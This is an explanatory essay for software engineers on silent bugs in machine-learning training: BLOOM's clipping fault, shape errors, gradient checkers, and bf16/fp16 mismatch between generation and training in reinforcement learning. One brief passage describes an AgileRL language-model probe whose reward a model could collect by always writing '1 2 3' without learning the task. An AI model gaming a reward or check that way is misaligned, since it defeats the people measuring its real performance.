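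Repeating runs is expensive. One Pong run took ten hours on 16 processor cores, so three took 480 core-hours and cost about $15. The runs also have to be scheduled, a problem that suits software engineers. In *My Reinforcement Learning Learnings*, Winter, who came from distributed systems, describes a short script that takes a version of the code and a list of settings, then starts as many identical runs as he asks for, each from a fresh copy of the code. Like the researchers at OpenAI, he also re-ran old versions, partly to check whether an earlier result was luck.

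### What has changed since 2018

Nobody today would need to start where Rahtz did. Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023) gives a checklist, compiled while reproducing OpenAI's 2019 code, of the small choices that matter when training language models on human feedback. Rahtz's program still needs Python 3.7 or older. In 2020 Cody Wild led a rewrite for the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, because the original worked only with its three tasks and one learning algorithm. Turning a single result into something other researchers can use is ordinary software engineering.

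AgileRL now also has probes for language models. In one, the prompt is a digit, and the model must divide it by 3 and reply with the remainder plus 1, so the answer to 7 is 2. The reward is 1 if the right digit appears anywhere in the reply and −1 if it doesn't. A model that always writes "1 2 3" would therefore earn a reward of 1 every time without learning the task. Some of AgileRL's example scripts also measure exact matches, which would expose this.

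Coding agents have changed the work more than libraries have. An agent can write a system like Rahtz's in hours, and it would very likely have found the missing normalisation by reading the code. It can keep the log and watch the runs overnight. But a ten-hour run still takes ten hours, and it may succeed with one seed and fail with another. Agents also produce ideas and fixes much faster than anyone can test them, so choosing the next run matters more. A well-maintained library doesn't remove the uncertainty either. *On The Mistaken Assumption Of Interchangeable Deep Reinforcement Learning Implementations* (Hundal, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) criticises studies that assume two implementations of the same algorithm will behave alike.

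### Rahtz's own verdict

Rahtz felt that his engineering had improved a lot. He could recognise common mistakes, and his workflow was much better. But he had been hoping to become a better researcher, and he writes, "I don't feel like my machine learning research ability improved much." He thought the harder part of research was finding ideas that are interesting and also concrete enough to try. Christiano and colleagues had already done that part for him. (This is research taste, which Google DeepMind's decision about sparse autoencoders illustrates better.)

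For a software engineer who wants to become a research engineer, this is a better result than Rahtz makes it sound, because he gained skills that research engineers use every day. Jan Leike and Shane Legg, two of the researchers whose system he had rebuilt, were also his co-authors on the DeepMind paper, though it is unknown how much the reproduction contributed to that.

Rahtz doubted that reproducing a paper had been the best use of his time. He thought he might have improved more at research by reading influential papers and writing critical summaries of them. He suggested that people who want both research and engineering skills find an interesting paper with clean code and try to extend it. That advice has probably aged better than the idea of rebuilding a system from scratch, because an agent can now do most of the rebuilding, but a person extending a paper still has to decide what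 is worth finding out.

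## A training run that went wrong without an error message

Rahtz worked alone and his worst bugs were in his own code, but in 2022 a team of experienced engineers lost weeks to a bug in a library, during a run too expensive to repeat. BigScience, an open research collaboration led by Hugging Face, was training BLOOM, a language model with 176 billion weights. Hugging Face's *The Technology Behind BLOOM Training* reports that the run used 384 GPUs for about three and a half months on a French government supercomputer. Engineers from Microsoft and NVIDIA, whose teams had written the training software, advised the project.

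### One model on 48 GPUs

BLOOM's weights take up 329 gigabytes, and a full checkpoint with the optimiser state takes 2.3 terabytes. Each GPU had 80 gigabytes of memory, so BigScience spread each copy of the model over 48 GPUs and trained eight copies together on different slices of the data. Different groups of GPUs held different layers. Within a layer, the team used tensor parallelism, which splits a weight tensor into pieces stored on different GPUs.

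Suppose a layer computes one output from two inputs, 1 and 3, using the weights 2 and 4. The output is 1 × 2 + 3 × 4 = 14. If one GPU holds the first weight and another holds the second, the first can compute only the 2 and the second only the 12. An operation called all-reduce then adds these partial results and gives both GPUs the total.

Some tensors are too small to be worth splitting. LayerNorm rescales the values passing through the network to a standard spread, then multiplies each by a learned weight and adds another learned number. In BLOOM it works on 14,336 values at a time, so the LayerNorms in all 70 layers have only about 4 million of the model's 176 billion weights. Splitting them would save almost no memory and require more messages between GPUs, so every GPU in the group keeps a full copy.

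Nothing forces these copies to stay equal. They start equal, and at each step every GPU should compute the same gradient and make the same change to its copy, so the copies should still be equal months later.

### Clipping on the first GPU only

Now and then a training step produces enormous gradients, and one update of that size can undo a lot of learning. Thomas (2026), in *Writing an LLM from scratch, part 32b*, suspects this of causing sudden jumps in his own model's loss, though he also considers a strange batch of data and trouble in the optimiser. The usual remedy is gradient clipping. If g is the list of all the gradients, ‖g‖ is its length (the square root of the sum of their squares) and c is a limit, the program replaces g with

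g · min(1, c / ‖g‖)

If the length is under the limit c, the factor is 1 and the gradients don't change. Otherwise, the factor shrinks every gradient in the same proportion so that the length equals c.

The gradient's length is awkward to compute on several GPUs, because a copied weight should count only once. If a split weight has a gradient of 3 and a copied one has a gradient of 4, the length is √(9 + 16) = 5. If four GPUs each add in their copy, the result is √(9 + 4 × 16) ≈ 8.5, and the program clips the gradients too much. Programs can avoid this by counting copied weights only on the first GPU, though every GPU still has to clip the gradient of its own copy.

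BigScience used an optimiser from DeepSpeed, Microsoft's library for training on many GPUs. Microsoft's Olatunji Ruwase had written it that January for a number format less likely to overflow than the one that had wrecked an earlier model. *Training with Confidence* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) explains that for tensors the team had not split, this optimiser clipped the gradients on the first GPU but not on the others. The optimiser may have used the list of weights meant for computing the gradient's length to decide what to clip as well, which would produce this fault.

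In a simplified example, the model has only one weight, a LayerNorm weight that equals 1.0 on every GPU. The gradient is 4, the gradient-clipping limit is 1, and the optimiser is plain gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.1.

| | First GPU | Other GPUs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient used | 4 × 1/4 = 1 | 4 |
| Change in the weight | −0.1 | −0.4 |
| New weight | 0.9 | 0.6 |

After one step the copies differ, and nothing later makes them match again. In practice the drift is slower, because Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, divides each gradient by a running average of its recent size. This division would cancel out the clipping if clipping always shrank the gradients by the same factor, but the factor changes from step to step, so the copies still drift.

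### Ten days of normal-looking loss

The program raised no exception, and the loss and accuracy looked normal. Each GPU's slice of the next layer always received its input from the same LayerNorm copy, so training could presumably compensate by adjusting the slice to suit that copy.

The problem appears when someone merges the pieces into one model, which can hold only one version of each LayerNorm. Jiang and colleagues reproduced the fault in a small language model on eight GPUs. Merging the copies raised validation loss by 1.1% after 2,000 steps and by 3.1% after 4,000. They didn't train for longer, so the effect after three and a half months of training is unknown.

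BigScience found the fault after ten days, while looking into a different error. Jiang and colleagues call this lucky, since the team might otherwise have noticed only when it came to use the finished model. They say in one place that diagnosing and resolving the problem took 12 days, and in another that detection took ten days and that merging the weights and limiting the damage took nine more. Training began on 11 March, and on 24 March an engineer proposed a temporary fix, which thomasw21 (2022), in *Sync layer norm*, describes as forcing the copies back into step. The 12 days may roughly cover the time up to this workaround, and the combined 19 days the time up to a full repair, but BigScience's dates don't confirm this.

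The workaround also had a silent bug. Every time the model used a LayerNorm, the program was supposed to add up the copies of each weight and divide by their number, but the adding operation wrote its result over its input. With four copies of a weight at 1.0, the first pass would use the correct average, 4/4 = 1, but leave every stored copy at 4. The second pass would then use 16/4 = 4. thomasw21 found the overwriting after a test that saved and resumed a run crashed, and had the program duplicate the weights before adding them. A colleague asked whether the operation could average instead of adding. It could, but averaging also changes the gradient, so someone would have to write a matching backward pass, a second calculation that an engineer making the same change in ordinary code wouldn't need to correct.

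The optimiser was so new that BigScience was running it from a branch that DeepSpeed had not yet merged. DeepSpeed's *bf16+pipeline parallelism* lists the change "Also clip all tp rank parameters", which is evidently the repair. It also lists "Matching loss with fp16", which suggests that the developers had compared the new optimiser's loss with the old one's. That test is sensible, but it can miss a fault that leaves the loss looking normal. About two years later, DeepSpeed's *Fix a convergence issues in TP topology caused by incorrect grad_norm* corrected a related mistake, in which the code again mixed up split and copied weights when computing the gradient's length.

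### A shape error that runs

BLOOM's fault needed several GPUs that each held a copy of the same weights. An engineer can make a silent error with six numbers.

A network that predicts one number per example, such as the price of a house, usually returns its predictions as a column. For three houses, the column has the shape (3, 1). The correct prices often come out of the dataset as a flat list with the shape (3). Subtracting one from the other raises no error even though the shapes differ, because PyTorch and similar libraries expand the tensors to a common shape, which is called broadcasting. PyTorch lines up the two shapes from the right, fills in a missing dimension as 1, and repeats any dimension of size 1 as needed. Here both tensors become 3 × 3.

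Suppose the predictions are 1, 2 and 3, and so are the correct answers. The program should get three zeros. It gets this:

| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Prediction 1** | 0 | −1 | −2 |
| **Prediction 2** | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| **Prediction 3** | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The usual loss for such a task is the average of the squared differences. The squares add up to 12, so the loss is 12/9, or 1.33, when it should be 0.

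Training then pushes the model toward predicting the average answer, 2, for every house, because that gives the lowest possible loss when the program compares every prediction with every answer. The loss falls by half, to 0.67, which would look like learning on a graph, even though the model has gone from perfect to useless.

A type checker reports no error, because both values are tensors. PyTorch's built-in squared-error function prints a warning when the shapes differ, but a hand-written subtraction does not. One line asserting that the two shapes are equal would stop the program immediately. Any software engineer can write that line, and the new habit is adding it before every subtraction that looks too simple to need it.

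### Looking at the numbers

Engineers debug at the level of tensors by working out what the numbers inside the program should be and then looking at the actual values. Two of the checks Karpathy recommends are more useful to an engineer who can interpret a failure.

One is the first loss, which for an untrained classifier with C classes should be near ln C, or 2.303 for the ten types of clothing. A language model chooses among all the tokens in its vocabulary, about 250,000 for BLOOM, so its first loss should be near ln(250,000), or 12.4. If the clothing classifier starts at 4.6, which is ln(100), someone may have given it 100 outputs. If the language model starts at 6.2, half the expected figure, then half the positions in the batch may be padding that adds nothing to the loss but still counts in the average. A first loss far above the expected figure usually means that the untrained network's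 outputs are too large, so it gives high probability to wrong answers. Gwardys makes this a warning rather than a failure in his library of automatic checks, and he found that some widely used models start out over-confident.

The other is training on a single batch until the model has memorised it. By default, Gwardys trains until the loss falls to a tenth of its starting value. The shape error above would narrowly miss this threshold. If the predictions begin at 0, the faulty loss starts at 4.67 and stops falling at 0.67, which is 14% of its starting value. An engineer in a hurry might accept that as close enough. Printing the predictions would expose the error, because all three would be 2.

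Printing is the most basic check, and engineers use it constantly. For the clothing classifier, a few lines of code could report the following for one batch:

| Tensor | What to expect | What a surprise might mean |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pictures | 64 × 28 × 28, values from 0 to 1 | A maximum of 255: nobody rescaled the pixels, as in Rahtz's reward predictor |
| Correct answers | 64 whole numbers from 0 to 9, well mixed | Nearly all the same: the data is in order of type |
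| Outputs | 64 × 10, with different rows | Identical rows: the pictures are not affecting the result |
| Gradients | A value for every weight, mostly not zero | None for one layer: the program never uses it |

Some checks don't require the engineer to know any value in advance. Gwardys replaces the first example in a batch with a duplicate of the second and runs the model again. In normal use, the outputs for the other examples should stay the same, because a prediction about one picture shouldn't depend on the other pictures in the batch. This check exposed a bug in GCViT, an image model in a popular library.

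### Comparing with a slow version

The most thorough check is to write a slow, simple version of the calculation and compare the results, as Raschka did with his cache. A loop over three houses, one subtraction at a time, would have given a loss of 0. But two correct programs seldom agree to the last digit when they add numbers in a different order or round them differently, so the engineer has to decide how large a difference matters.

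Wen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Plumbline*, describe a system that Amazon uses to check training programs, including an explicit rule for this. The system runs one training step in the fast program and one in the model's published code, on an ordinary processor at high precision. For each part of the model, it compares the fast program's gradients, g, with the reference gradients, r:

s = ‖g − r‖ / ‖r‖

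It then measures, in the same way, how much two identical runs of the fast program differ and how much the reference differs between low and high precision. Both differences are harmless. The check fails if s is more than four times the larger one.

Suppose the reference gradients are 3 and 4, so ‖r‖ is 5. Identical runs differ by 0.001 and runs at the two precisions differ by 0.008, so the limit is 4 × 0.008, or 0.032. If the fast program gives 3.1 and 4, s is 0.1/5, or 0.02, and it passes. If it gives 3 and 4.5, s is 0.5/5, or 0.1, and it fails. The factor of four is a judgement, but the team chooses it before anyone sees the result, because an engineer who has already seen the difference can always find a limit that lets the program pass.

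Other checks in Plumbline allow no tolerance. Before loading a saved model, it fills every weight with NaN, the marker for an invalid number, so any weight that the loading code skips is still NaN afterward. To test saving, it trains for one step with a learning rate of 0, which should leave the weights unchanged, and confirms that the exported weights are identical to the originals. Where a tolerance might hide a fault, Plumbline also introduces a fault deliberately, and the test passes only if it detects that fault.

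In September and October 2026, Wen and colleagues applied these checks to five new models in three training frameworks and found 61 problems, 32 of them silent. They counted a cause again if it appeared in a second framework. The models were new and the software was changing fast, so faults were likely to be most common there, and the count doesn't show how often established programs are wrong. A coding agent did most of the work, choosing what to run and looking for causes. A person approved its plans and confirmed each problem. People also decided which new checks to accept, and the agent couldn't change the rules for passing.

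### Where silent errors come from

Jiang and colleagues collected 88 silent errors whose causes were known, mostly from the public bug reports of machine learning libraries.

| Location of the cause | Share | Typical fault |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The user's own code | 32% | Forgetting to clear the old gradients |
| The training framework | 32% | BLOOM's clipping |
| Mathematical operations | 12% | An inaccurate matrix multiplication |
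| Hardware and drivers | 12% | Corrupted memory or messages |
| Compiler | 8% | Running an outdated version of the code |
| Other | 4% | |

The share for user code is probably too low, because people report a bug to a library when they think the library is at fault, and they rarely report their own mistakes anywhere. The table also omits errors that nobody noticed. Even so, it should worry a software engineer who is used to trusting the compiler and the hardware and suspecting only recent changes. A recent change is still the best first guess, but that guess is wrong more often in this work.

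The same researchers built TrainCheck, a tool that looks for broken invariants, rules that should hold throughout a run. It records which functions small working programs call and how their weights change, then generates candidate rules that fit. For example, an optimiser step must change the weights, and the program must clear the gradients before computing new ones. TrainCheck then checks a new program against these rules during training.

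BLOOM's fault breaks the rule that copies of a weight on different GPUs must be equal. TrainCheck learned this rule from a run on two GPUs, but it also had to learn when the rule applies, because most weights are split across GPUs and their corresponding tensors are supposed to differ. In the recorded runs, the rule failed 38 times for every time it held when applied to all matching weights, so an ordinary statistical filter would have discarded it. TrainCheck instead identified the exceptions by a label in the program that marks which tensors are split. In a reproduction of the fault, clipping first went wrong at the second step, and TrainCheck reported it at the third.

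Jiang and colleagues tested TrainCheck on 20 real silent errors, and it caught 18 of them within one step of the fault. Detectors that monitored the loss, accuracy and overall size of the gradients caught two, both in models that had stopped learning entirely. False alarms were below 2% when TrainCheck had five or six similar programs to learn from, though someone still has to read the reports. In one case it reported 100 violations, of which 52 pointed to the real fault.

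One of the two errors TrainCheck missed was a miscalculated number of training steps, which made runs stop early. A unit test could have caught that, since anyone can work out the right number by hand. TrainCheck stores only a fingerprint of each tensor, which can show that two copies differ but not that a value is far too large. It would therefore probably have missed Rahtz's unscaled pixels.

Checks on the model alone find far fewer of these errors. Gwardys judged that testing a model before training could find only 3 of the 18 errors that the TrainCheck team had released publicly, a small share like the 3 in 28 from Stack Overflow. Most of the others were in distributed training, compilers and frameworks. Testing every layer of a network therefore covers only a small part of what can go wrong silently.

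Bugs in the communication between GPUs are particularly easy to miss. *TTrace* (2025) describes another checking tool, which found all 11 silent bugs that its developers had reproduced from two NVIDIA libraries, and three new ones. A missing all-reduce is a classic communication bug. In the example of the split layer, one GPU would continue with 2 and the other with 12, when both should have 14. Both values are ordinary numbers of the right shape, and the bug would never show up in a program running on one GPU.

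### What an infrastructure engineer already knows

An engineer who has run a replicated database already knows that copies drift apart and compares checksums to catch it. The same comparison would have exposed BLOOM's fault within a few steps, with almost no overhead. But a database engineer would not have known that LayerNorm weights are copies while most of the other weights on the same GPUs are not.

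Bisection also works well. It finds the change that broke a program by testing the midpoint of the program's history, then the midpoint of the half that contains the fault, and so on. Searching 64 changes takes six tests, or six nights if each test is an overnight run, so engineers need a short test that gives the same result every time. Argonne National Laboratory's *pretraining llms* (2026) describes one. The laboratory maintains its own version of a training library and brought in outside updates 46 times in seven weeks. Before accepting an update, it trains for 50 steps with all randomness fixed. The loss, the size of the gradients and the peak memory must match the previous version exactly, and if they don't, the engineers bisect. This test only detects changes, so it would miss a fault like BLOOM's if the previous version already contained it.

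Infrastructure engineers are best prepared for faults that stop the machines. In May 2022 the BLOOM run hung while computing its loss on validation data, because some processes were waiting for responses that would never come. The team ran a tool across all the machines to print what every process was doing, which gave it everything it needed to analyse the problem (stas00 (2022), in *[valid] deadlock workaround*). Someone who has traced a stuck request through a dozen web services would know what to do, even with little or no knowledge of machine learning.

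The clipping fault gave no such starting point, and more recent faults can be even subtler. *Broken Symmetry in BF16 Attention* (2026) describes a small language model whose loss and gradient size were normal through 25 billion tokens of training. By 30 billion tokens, the gradients had grown enormously and the loss was getting worse, but there were no NaNs. Almost all of the gradient was numerical error from the backward pass in two layers. Clipping could have limited the size of each update but not corrected its direction, because it would have shrunk the error and the true gradient equally. The forward pass was correct, so an engineer who checked only the model's outputs would have missed the fault. Finding it required computing the same gradients more precisely and comparing the results.

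## The same model giving different answers in training and in use

Rounding can spoil a training run even when every program is correct, unlike BLOOM's clipping fault, which was a coding error. In reinforcement learning of language models, one program usually generates the text and another computes the gradients. Both load the same weights, but they round differently, so they compute slightly different probabilities for the same tokens. This mismatch sometimes makes training collapse.

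Most software engineers know that 0.1 + 0.2 isn't exactly 0.3 in floating-point arithmetic, and they don't use it for money. They can usually ignore rounding otherwise, because ordinary programs keep about 16 significant digits, but much of the arithmetic in a language model keeps only two or three.

### Range and precision

A floating-point number is like scientific notation in binary. One bit holds the sign, the exponent bits set the range (how large or small a number can be), and the fraction bits set the precision (how close together two different numbers can be).

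| Format | Exponent bits | Fraction bits | Largest number | Next number after 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| fp32 | 8 | 23 | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 1.0000001 |
| fp16 | 5 | 10 | 65,504 | 1.00098 |
| bf16 | 8 | 7 | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 1.0078 |

The 16-bit formats fp16 and bf16 take half the memory of fp32, and GPUs multiply numbers in these formats much faster. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts their precision at about 3.3 decimal digits for fp16 and 2.4 for bf16.

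Between 256 and 512, bf16 can represent only even numbers. The sum 256 + 1 falls halfway between 256 and 258, and the usual rounding rule gives 256. A loop that counts by ones therefore never gets past 256 in bf16, or past 2,048 in fp16.

The weakness of fp16 is its narrow range. The value of e¹² is about 162,755, which is over the maximum, so the program stores infinity instead, an error called overflow. Numbers can also underflow, which means they are so small that they get stored as zero. The smallest positive number in fp16 is about 6 × 10⁻⁸, so a gradient of 10⁻⁸ becomes zero and has no effect on its weight.

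Loss scaling keeps such gradients from rounding to zero. The program multiplies the loss by, say, 1,024 before the backward pass, which makes every gradient 1,024 times larger. The gradient of 10⁻⁸ becomes about 10⁻⁵, which fp16 can hold. The program then converts it to fp32 and divides by 1,024 before the optimiser step. Too large a factor causes overflow, so libraries adjust it during training. They raise it after many steps without overflow, and when they find an infinite gradient, they lower it and skip that step.

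Rounding can also erase small weight updates. Adding 0.000001 to a weight of 1 in bf16 gives 1. Training programs therefore usually keep a master copy of the weights in fp32, apply the updates there, and round to 16 bits for the forward and backward passes. Engineers call this mixed precision.

### Softmax and the order of addition

A model turns its scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which divides e^score for each option by the sum of e^score over all options. With scores of 12, 11 and 10 in fp16, e¹² overflows to infinity, so the sum is infinite too. The first probability is then infinity divided by infinity, which is NaN, and the other two are 0.

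Libraries avoid this by first subtracting the largest score from every score. The scores become 0, −1 and −2, their exponentials are 1, 0.368 and 0.135, and the probabilities are 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0%. The subtraction divides every exponential by e¹², which cancels out in the probabilities, and no exponential can exceed 1. An engineer who omits this step from a softmax may not notice for a long time, because in fp32 the calculation fails only when a score passes about 88.

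The order of addition also matters. In bf16, (256 + 1) + 1 is 256, but 256 + (1 + 1) is 258. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines in September 2025, gives an example in ordinary Python, where adding the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders produced 102 different totals. A language model adds up thousands of numbers at a time, and a GPU splits each sum among its processors in whatever way is fastest for that job, so two correct programs seldom agree to the last digit.

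### Two programs with one set of weights

Teams use one specialised program to generate text, often the open-source vLLM, and another to train on it. The generating program writes one token at a time and uses a cache like Brockman's, while the training program processes the whole text at once. The two programs also round numbers differently.

This matters because reinforcement learning assumes that the answers it learns from came up as often as the training program's probabilities imply. Suppose the training program gives an answer a probability of 50% and the generating program gives it 40%. In 100 attempts, the answer appears 40 times instead of 50. Importance sampling corrects this by counting each appearance 50/40 = 1.25 times, which brings the total back to 50.

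The probability of a long answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so the logarithm of this ratio is the sum of the differences in log-probability, one per token. If each of 10,000 tokens has an independent error of about 0.001, positive or negative, most of the errors cancel:

√10,000 × 0.001 = 0.1

The ratio is then typically between about 0.9 and 1.1, which does little harm. If all the errors have the same sign, they add up:

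10,000 × 0.001 = 10

The ratio is now e¹⁰, or about 22,000, so a single answer could outweigh everything else in the batch. In practice, programs cap such a ratio or discard the answer, which keeps training steadier but makes the correction inexact.

The size of the difference depends on the setup and how it is measured. *How Much Training-Inference Mismatch Can On-Policy Distillation Tolerate?* (2026) reports a difference of 0.0008 per token for unmodified vLLM in bf16, while *Relax* (2026) reports an average absolute difference of 0.0122 for a model with 4 billion weights.

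### Switching back to fp16

By 2025, nearly everyone trained language models in bf16. In *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025) argued that bf16's low precision was the root cause of the mismatch and that switching to the older fp16 format would almost remove it.

A model with 1.5 billion weights answered each competition mathematics question 32 times, and a training program then computed the probabilities of the same answers. In bf16, the gap between these probabilities and those from the program that generated the answers grew with the length of the answer. In fp16, the gap was about 24 times smaller. The model scored about the same in both formats.

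The training experiments used the 1,460 problems in a standard collection that the model solved in 20% to 80% of 40 attempts. Since the model could already solve each of these occasionally, a sound algorithm should bring its accuracy close to 100%, and falling well short would suggest a problem with the algorithm. The engineer therefore knows in advance what result to expect, which isn't true of most training runs.

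They tried several versions of GRPO in two training libraries, VeRL and Oat. GRPO is an algorithm that samples a group of answers to each question and reinforces the ones that score above the group's average.

| Format and correction | Best training accuracy | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| bf16, none | 73% in VeRL, 84% in Oat | Collapsed |
| bf16, token by token | 82% in VeRL, 88% in Oat | Collapsed |
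| bf16, whole answers | 95% | Stable but slow |
| fp16 | 99% | Stable |

On a separate test, the 2024 AIME mathematics competition, the best bf16 run reached 34% and fp16 reached 39%. With fp16, the choice of algorithm hardly mattered. Training in bf16 and generating in fp32 also stopped the collapse, but generation took nearly three times as long.

Qi and colleagues found the same advantage in other models, including one with 14 billion weights and one with 30 billion. They don't claim that fp16 is always best, and they warn that it might overflow in extremely large models. According to Unsloth's *FP16 vs BF16 for RL*, versions of vLLM before 0.11.0 had a broken attention calculation on A100 GPUs, which Qi and colleagues used for the 1,460 problems. The bug may have affected their results, but Unsloth doesn't show that it did, and its own tests also favoured fp16.

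### Later replies

Other teams soon confirmed that fp16 narrows the gap. In *Relax*, fp16 cut the difference from 0.0122 to 0.0016, and the model began earning positive rewards after about 15 steps instead of 30, though both runs ended with nearly the same reward. *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also reports steadier training in fp16.

But Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Precision*, switched to fp16 and saw much the same collapse as in bf16. A lower learning rate did suppress the mismatch. Answers suddenly became about three times longer well before the collapse, and the researchers stabilised training by starting to halve the learning rate soon after that increase. They think training moves the weights into a region where small rounding differences have larger effects, so the mismatch is a problem of optimisation as well as arithmetic.

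If so, the mismatch might be only a symptom of a run that is already failing. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) describes a control for testing this, a generating program that matches the training program to the last bit. With this program, a 30-billion-weight model kept improving and reached a training reward of 0.753. When vLLM replaced it and everything else stayed the same, the reward peaked at about 0.574 and then fell to 0.255. The mismatch can therefore cause a collapse by itself, even if a bad learning rate can make it worse.

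In that study's measurements on a smaller model, the average difference per token was small, but a few tokens differed by nearly 1 in log-probability, or a factor of about 2.7 in probability. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training–Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, explain many of the extreme cases in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their many subnetworks. A tiny rounding difference can change which subnetworks the model uses, and the calculations then diverge. In the ordinary model they tested, the differences were about as small as rounding would predict.

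The newest reply, from NVIDIA, is *Closing the BF16–FP16 Convergence Speed Gap in RL Post-Training with Stochastic Rounding* (Nazemi, Rybakov and colleagues, 2026). The team trained the same 1.5-billion-weight model on the same 1,460 problems as Qi and colleagues. In bf16, the model collapsed only when vLLM's compiler optimisations were on, and turning them off made each step less than 2% slower. The GPUs and batch sizes were different, so this isn't an exact repeat, but it suggests that those optimisations may cause much of what Qi and colleagues blamed on bf16.

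In Nazemi and colleagues' experiments, fp16 learned faster than bf16 even when the two programs agreed exactly. A typical weight in the model is about 0.025, and at that size the bf16 copy the model uses changes only after the weight has moved by more than 0.000061. Each update is about 0.000001, so this takes about 61 updates in the same direction, compared with about eight in fp16. After the first round of training, 9.21% of the fp16 weights had changed but only 1.16% of the bf16 weights.

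Their remedy is stochastic rounding. A number a quarter of the way from one bf16 value to the next rounds up a quarter of the time, so small updates are preserved on average. With this change, models trained in bf16 learned as fast as those trained in fp16.

### More precision on one side

An engineer who suspects rounding will probably want to raise the precision somewhere, and raising it only in the training program can stop a model from learning. In Hugging Face's *Defeating the trainer-generator precision mismatch in TRL* (2026), a small model earned more reward for shorter answers, so it only had to learn to stop immediately. It failed to learn this in 100 steps when generation ran in bf16 and training was computed in fp32. It succeeded when both programs computed in the same format, whether bf16, fp32 or fp16. In the bf16 case, the training program also had to keep its master weights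 in fp32.

The cause was a safety feature of the algorithm, which stops pushing a token's probability further once it has moved past a set limit in the desired direction. Here rounding alone moved some tokens past the limit, so the program ignored them even though their probability hadn't really changed. By step 50, rounding had shifted the ratio by more than 10% for about a quarter of the tokens.

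The differences were also biased in one direction. In fp32, Hugging Face's log-probability was on average 0.0105 lower per token than the generating program's, which adds up to about −10 over 1,000 tokens. Part of this is unavoidable, because the generating program picks a token more often when it overestimates that token's probability.

Qi and colleagues had tried the opposite combination, with the extra precision in generation, and it worked. So the two programs don't always need the same format, but it is safer to match them first and raise the precision afterwards. The *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) compared fp16 with bf16 and kept bf16, after moving a few sensitive operations to fp32 in both programs. fp16 looks like one good remedy among several, and the claim that precision is the root cause looks too strong.

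### Why BLOOM's developers went the other way

BigScience had abandoned fp16 three years before Qi and colleagues recommended it. According to *BLOOM* (2022), earlier experiments with a model of 104 billion weights became unstable and never recovered. The team suspected overflow in fp16. Its older GPUs didn't support bf16, but the ones it later used for BLOOM did, and switching to bf16 solved the problem.

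Both decisions can be right because pretraining depends more on the format's range and reinforcement learning depends more on its precision. Pretraining starts from random weights, and nobody knows how large the numbers inside the model will become during training. A single overflow can do lasting damage, while small rounding errors matter less because no second program has to reproduce the probabilities. Reinforcement learning starts from a pretrained model, so the numbers usually stay within a known range. Precision matters more there because the updates are tiny and two programs have to compute matching probabilities.

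Model size also matters. When Nazemi and colleagues trained a model with 397 billion weights in fp16, values overflowed frequently even with a loss-scaling factor of only 1,024. Each overflow wasted a step and all the answers generated for it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends bf16 for reinforcement learning for much the same reason, since the gradients are noisy and spiky. An engineer who has memorised either rule will sometimes choose the wrong format, and needs to ask whether range or precision is likely to run out first.

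### Eighty answers to one question

A mismatch can occur even with a single program. Thinking Machines gave a model with 235 billion weights the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times and got 80 different answers. The answers should all have been identical, because the test used temperature 0, the setting at which the program always picks the most probable token.

All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". The two continuations were presumably so close in probability that rounding differences changed which one ranked higher. Once one token differed, the rest of the answer could differ too.

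Changes in batch size cause the same model to give different answers. A server processes requests in groups whose size depends on how many people are using it, and the GPU splits its sums differently for different sizes. Engineers used to running web services don't expect heavy traffic to change the answers, only to slow them down. Many blame the GPU's parallel threads, which finish in an unpredictable order, but when Thinking Machines multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU, the results were identical to the last bit.

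The fix is to add the numbers in the same order regardless of batch size. With this change, all 1,000 answers were identical. The method is slower: in a speed test on a smaller model, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 42. Thinking Machines also used it to make generation and training agree exactly, and reinforcement learning then ran smoothly. A run with neither exact agreement nor importance sampling collapsed.

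### The most likely token goes missing

A precision fault can also affect users of a released model. In August and early September 2025, three bugs lowered the quality of answers from Anthropic's Claude. One of them, described in the company's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, began with a precision mismatch inside a single program.

The program computed next-token probabilities in bf16, but the compiler converted some of the operations to fp32 because the chip ran them faster that way. The operations then gave different results for which token was most probable, and sometimes the program dropped that token. Anthropic doesn't give the numbers, but this could happen if the best token had a probability of 0.4010, which bf16 rounds to 0.4004. If one operation found the maximum in fp32 and another kept only the tokens that reached it in bf16, the program would drop the best token.

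Anthropic had noticed the missing tokens in December 2024 and added a workaround. In August 2025 its engineers fixed the precision problem and removed the workaround because it no longer seemed necessary. But the workaround had also been hiding a compiler bug in a fast, approximate method of finding the most probable tokens. This method sometimes returned completely wrong results, depending on the batch size, unrelated operations before or after it, and even whether debugging tools were on.

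Removing a workaround after fixing its cause is good engineering practice. Here it also needed a test comparing the fast method with an exact one at many batch sizes. Anthropic's usual evaluations didn't detect the fault, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so one bad token may not change the final score. The company switched to the exact method and accepted a small loss of speed.

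### How often precision is to blame

In *EKKA*, Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied 70 resolved reports of silent errors in vLLM and SGLang, another program for running language models. They traced about 19.4% to numerical precision, with no mistake in the logic. The rest came from faults in the serving program, the model's code or the low-level GPU routines, so an engineer who blames every odd result on rounding will usually be wrong. The study covers only errors that someone noticed, reported and resolved, and the share among all errors could be quite different.

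In one case, the accuracy of Google's Gemma 3 on a standard test dropped by nearly 30% without warning. Developers spent months pursuing wrong explanations before they found that the program was misusing a type of attention limited to nearby tokens.

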